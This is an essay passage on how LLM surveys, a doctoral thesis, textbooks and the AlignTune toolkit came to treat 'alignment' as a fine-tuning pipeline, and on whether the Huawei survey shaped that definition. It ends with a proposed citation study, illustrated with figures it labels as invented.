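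In their survey, Zhao and colleagues divide the subject into pretraining, adaptation, utilization and evaluation. Early versions split adaptation into instruction tuning, meant mainly to unlock a model's abilities, and alignment tuning, meant to fit its behavior to human values or preferences. This placed alignment at a fixed point in a model's development, after it has learned to follow instructions and before anyone uses it.

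This division defines alignment more narrowly than the Huawei survey did a few months later. Zhao and colleagues call SFT "instruction tuning" and do not count it as alignment tuning. In the Huawei survey, Wang and colleagues treat SFT as the beginning of alignment and RLHF as a further improvement. Most of the 27 models in their table of aligned models had learned only by imitating responses, so they would not count as aligned under the earlier division. Song's 2026 survey is closer to Zhao and colleagues, since it reserves "alignment tuning" for training on preferences.

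Zhao and colleagues also offer a reason why a production order would appeal to researchers. They write that research on large language models is no longer clearly separate from engineering, since anyone who trains a capable model has to handle large-scale data and distributed computing. Meanwhile, companies keep many training details secret. A survey that follows the engineers' steps tells outsiders how to build a model, which they badly want to know.

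### Surveys of preferences, and a thesis

Some later surveys focus on preferences instead of alignment but keep much of the same order. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint that ACM Computing Surveys published in 2026, begins with the sources and formats of human feedback, then covers ways to model preferences and use them in training, and ends with the evaluation of aligned models. This order resembles the three Huawei stages, although the data here are judgments instead of example answers to imitate.

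Gao and colleagues made a more useful change in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), which breaks every method into a model, data, feedback and an algorithm. Feedback includes anything that judges a response, whether a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests on code. This gives judgments the clear place they lack in the Huawei outline and makes it easy to see when two methods with different names differ only in who or what does the judging. But feedback is still a component of a training system, and a team can fill in all four components without deciding whose judgment ought to count.

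The closest descendant of the Huawei outline is a doctoral thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). It states that alignment unfolds in "three foundational phases": data collection, training and evaluation. The background chapter has a section on each, and the thesis then sorts five research projects into the phases:

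| Phase | Project | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lion | Finds instructions that a student model handles badly and generates more like them |
| Data | Web Reconstruction | Turns raw web pages into instruction data |
| Training | Learning to Edit | Teaches a model to use updated facts when it answers |
| Training | Bridging and Modeling Correlations | Refines DPO by making the two responses in a pair more alike |
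| Evaluation | FollowBench | Tests whether a model obeys several constraints at once |

Learning to Edit shows how the outline broadens the meaning of "alignment". It trains a model to answer correctly after a fact has changed, for example when a company has a new chief executive. Many people would call this keeping a model up to date, but the thesis chapter on it is titled "Aligning Large Language Models with Knowledge Editing". The project is classified under alignment training because it fine-tunes a model after pretraining. It would be hard to place in a survey organized by the ways a model's goals can go wrong.

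The thesis probably took its outline directly from the survey. Their similar headings are weak evidence of this, since the order is so common. The mistake about Self-Instruct and ChatGPT, which appears in both, is better evidence because two writers are unlikely to make it independently. The thesis also uses the survey's notation, and its acknowledgments thank a Yufei Wang and a Xingshan Zeng as collaborators, names that match two of the survey's nine authors. But borrowing between collaborators doesn't show that the survey influenced researchers who didn't know its authors.

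### Textbooks and software

Xiao and Zhu brought the idea of an alignment stage into their textbook. In the preface, they write that a pretrained model is "fine-tuned, aligned, and prompted", but their chapter on alignment treats all three steps as parts of the alignment stage. Unlike the Huawei survey, the chapter has no heading for evaluation. It discusses how to build datasets as part of fine-tuning.

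The examples in that chapter show how much the stage now includes. The sample SFT data includes prompts to summarize an article about solar energy, classify an email as spam, translate a short sentence into French and extract a company's revenue from an earnings report. Fine-tuning a model to recognize spam therefore counts as alignment, although before 2020 a student would have called it text classification.

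A later part of the chapter, "Step-by-step Alignment", uses a mathematics problem that asks for the largest number of apps Jessica could have on her phone if the number is divisible by 5 and adding 10 more would still give her fewer than 50. Two model answers both arrive at 35, but the second contains mistakes along the way, which only a reward for each step can penalize. This is a sensible explanation of a useful technique, but the only human preference involved is for correct mathematics. The book's chapter on reasoning also has a section on the technique, so even Xiao and Zhu do not seem to treat it as purely a matter of alignment.

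They do say that the term is wider. The chapter's summary calls AI alignment "a wide-ranging concept" and mentions robots and self-driving cars. It also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure a machine has the purpose we really want. The Hong Kong thesis quotes the same sentence. In both works the warning comes before or after many pages on fine-tuning a language model, but it does not determine what those pages cover.

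Software makes the narrow meaning even more concrete. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) at the company Lexsi Labs built AlignTune, a toolkit with separate modules for data, rewards, training and evaluation. It puts a common interface on two existing training libraries, TRL and Unsloth. They did this because loading Unsloth modifies a shared library, so two experiments with identical settings can train differently if they load their software in a different order. A researcher could mistake this for a difference between two alignment methods.

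They call such interference one of the main obstacles in alignment research, along with scattered reward code and pipelines that nobody can reproduce. All three are real problems for someone comparing DPO with PPO, but a researcher who worries that a model might deceive its developers would list very different ones. The toolkit's definition of misalignment includes a poor fit with "product requirements", which would cover a model that writes in the wrong house style.

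AlignTune comes with 43 reward functions, according to the paper, although its catalogue lists only 39. They include honesty and harmlessness, but also brevity, engagement and financial accuracy, and a user can combine them with weights. One code example gives length a weight of 0.3, sentiment 0.4 and safety 0.3. Suppose each function returns a score from 0 to 1, and a model writes two responses:

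| Response | Length | Sentiment | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cheerful and dangerous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Shorter, neutral and safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |

The dangerous response gets the higher total. The example then trains a reward model to predict such totals and uses it for PPO. Nobody has compared any responses at this point, so the procedure has the form of RLHF without the human feedback, at least in the reward. The weights are only there to show how the code works, and a careful user would choose others. But whoever sets them is also deciding what the model should be aligned to, and the program sets them in one line among the settings for batch size and learning rate.

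### Alignment as one part of post-training

By 2025 some surveys had started to use "post-training" as the general term and treat alignment as one part of it. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) divides the field into fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, and integration and adaptation. It puts RLHF and DPO under alignment but SFT under fine-tuning, so the first of InstructGPT's three steps is in a different chapter from the other two.

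The division also moves two topics that fit badly under alignment. Memory-saving methods such as LoRA mostly go under efficiency, next to model compression. Knowledge editing goes under adaptation, so the Hong Kong project on updated facts would no longer count as alignment. This is clearly better for a reader who wants to know what a method is for. The survey is less reliable as history. It dates the arrival of RLHF to 2021, but Ouyang and colleagues trace the method to work on simulated robots and Atari games published in 2017.

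Lambert makes a similar division in the September 2026 edition of his book. He describes post-training as a set of techniques that make a model more useful for later tasks. Its three main methods are instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF and mostly affects style) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RLHF, which dominated the subject in early 2023, is now "just one piece of post-training".

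| Method | Huawei survey | Xiao and Zhu | Tie | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | Alignment | Alignment | Fine-tuning | Instruction fine-tuning |
| RLHF and DPO | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment | Preference fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No heading | Mostly reasoning | Reasoning | Verifiable rewards |

The last row probably explains why the word "alignment" lost ground. When nearly all training after pretraining aimed to produce a polite and helpful chatbot, calling the whole process alignment made little practical difference. The name began to matter once developers were putting substantial resources into mathematics and code. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1 went through four steps. The developers fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 reasoning examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They used the resulting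 model to generate about 800,000 new examples, three quarters of them on reasoning, and fine-tuned on those. Only the fourth step used reward models for general preferences, alongside more reasoning problems, so "alignment" would be an odd name for the whole process.

R1's reinforcement learning used about 147,000 processor-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. He expects post-training's share of computing time to keep growing, and most of the new work he describes concerns reasoning and agents.

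Lambert doesn't say outright that post-training now has more goals than alignment, and he uses "alignment" inconsistently. In the summary of his chapters, he describes the core training methods, including those in the chapter on reasoning, as ways to align models with human preferences. His book and Tie's survey both replaced "alignment" as the name for the field, but they still describe it mainly as a series of things that developers do to a model. Lambert's book has one part on training and one on data, with evaluation among the practical questions at the end. Tie's survey has a separate chapter on datasets, though none on evaluation.

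### Did the surveys set the definition?

Surveys that divide alignment into data, training and evaluation may describe what researchers were already doing. The dates fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that researchers learned to see alignment this way from the surveys.

Lambert dates the first open RLHF tools to before ChatGPT. Soon after ChatGPT's release, groups outside the big companies built Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Dolly by fine-tuning existing models on limited human data and a lot of generated text. They had little choice, because Lambert estimates that preference data cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which most of them couldn't afford. DPO was cheaper, but its paper appeared only in May 2023, and the first influential models trained with it came in the autumn, after researchers found that it needed a lower learning rate. When Wang and colleagues published their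 survey in July 2023, SFT was almost the only kind of alignment outsiders could practice.

Lambert also recalls a common saying of the time, that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment". People who said this were already using "alignment" for what they were able to do. Lambert took part in these events but wrote about them later, and he gives no exact date for the saying, so his account doesn't prove that it came before the survey. But his account explains well why most of the "aligned" models in the survey's table had been through SFT, which is what one would expect in a record of work by groups with small budgets.

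OpenAI's use of the word "alignment" in the InstructGPT paper also predates all of these surveys. A survey can't have originated a definition taken from the first paper it discusses, but it could have made the definition more common or kept it in use longer.

There is good evidence that reviews can have this kind of effect. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) studied millions of journal articles and found that papers generally lost citations after a formal review cited them, because later authors cited the review instead. A few papers that connected separate groups of work gained attention, and these papers and the review together became a shorthand for the whole topic. If alignment follows this pattern, an author who needed a reference for "alignment" in 2024 would cite a survey and perhaps InstructGPT, and skip the older and more varied work behind them.

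That account is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on alignment surveys. McMahan and McFarland studied journals, where a review may be the standard reference on its topic for years. In machine learning, several surveys of one topic can appear on arXiv within months, so each is less able to redirect attention. An author may also cite a survey in the first sentence of a paper as a courtesy, without using anything in it.

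ArXiv's October 2025 rule on review articles might strengthen the position of the early surveys, because it delays any new survey with a different outline while the surveys of 2023 and 2024 remain available. But the rule came more than two years after the Huawei survey, so it can't explain how the outline first spread. The rule may also weaken the early surveys' position if reviewers insist on new perspectives and reject surveys that repeat a familiar outline.

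Publication counts don't settle the matter either. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. In a field this divided, one group could use a narrow definition for years without hearing many objections from the other. But these figures only measure who works with whom, so they don't show which papers treat alignment as a production process or where that idea came from.

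All of this evidence is circumstantial. A citation study could do much better if it followed the same authors over time. Researchers would collect papers on fine-tuning from before and after July 2023 and mark each one that calls plain SFT "alignment". They would then compare authors who cited the Huawei survey with similar authors who cited only InstructGPT. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works:

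| Authors | Papers calling SFT "alignment", before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later cited the survey | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Cited only InstructGPT | 28% | 45% | +17 points |

With these results, the survey's apparent effect would be 3 points, and the other 17 would come from a change that was happening anyway. If the second group had moved only from 28% to 31%, the apparent effect would be 17 points. The two groups would need to have similar subjects and budgets, because a university group that can afford only SFT has reasons unrelated to the survey to call SFT "alignment".

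The study would miss anyone who picked up the definition from a colleague or a lecture and never cited the survey. Researchers could look for those cases by searching the papers, theses and course notes of the past three years for the survey's mistakes. Besides the error about Self-Instruct, the survey lists LIMA at 6,000 examples instead of 1,000. An author who repeats the wrong number almost certainly got it from the survey or from someone who had read it. Searching for both errors would take little work and would give a minimum for how widely the survey's account of alignment has spread.
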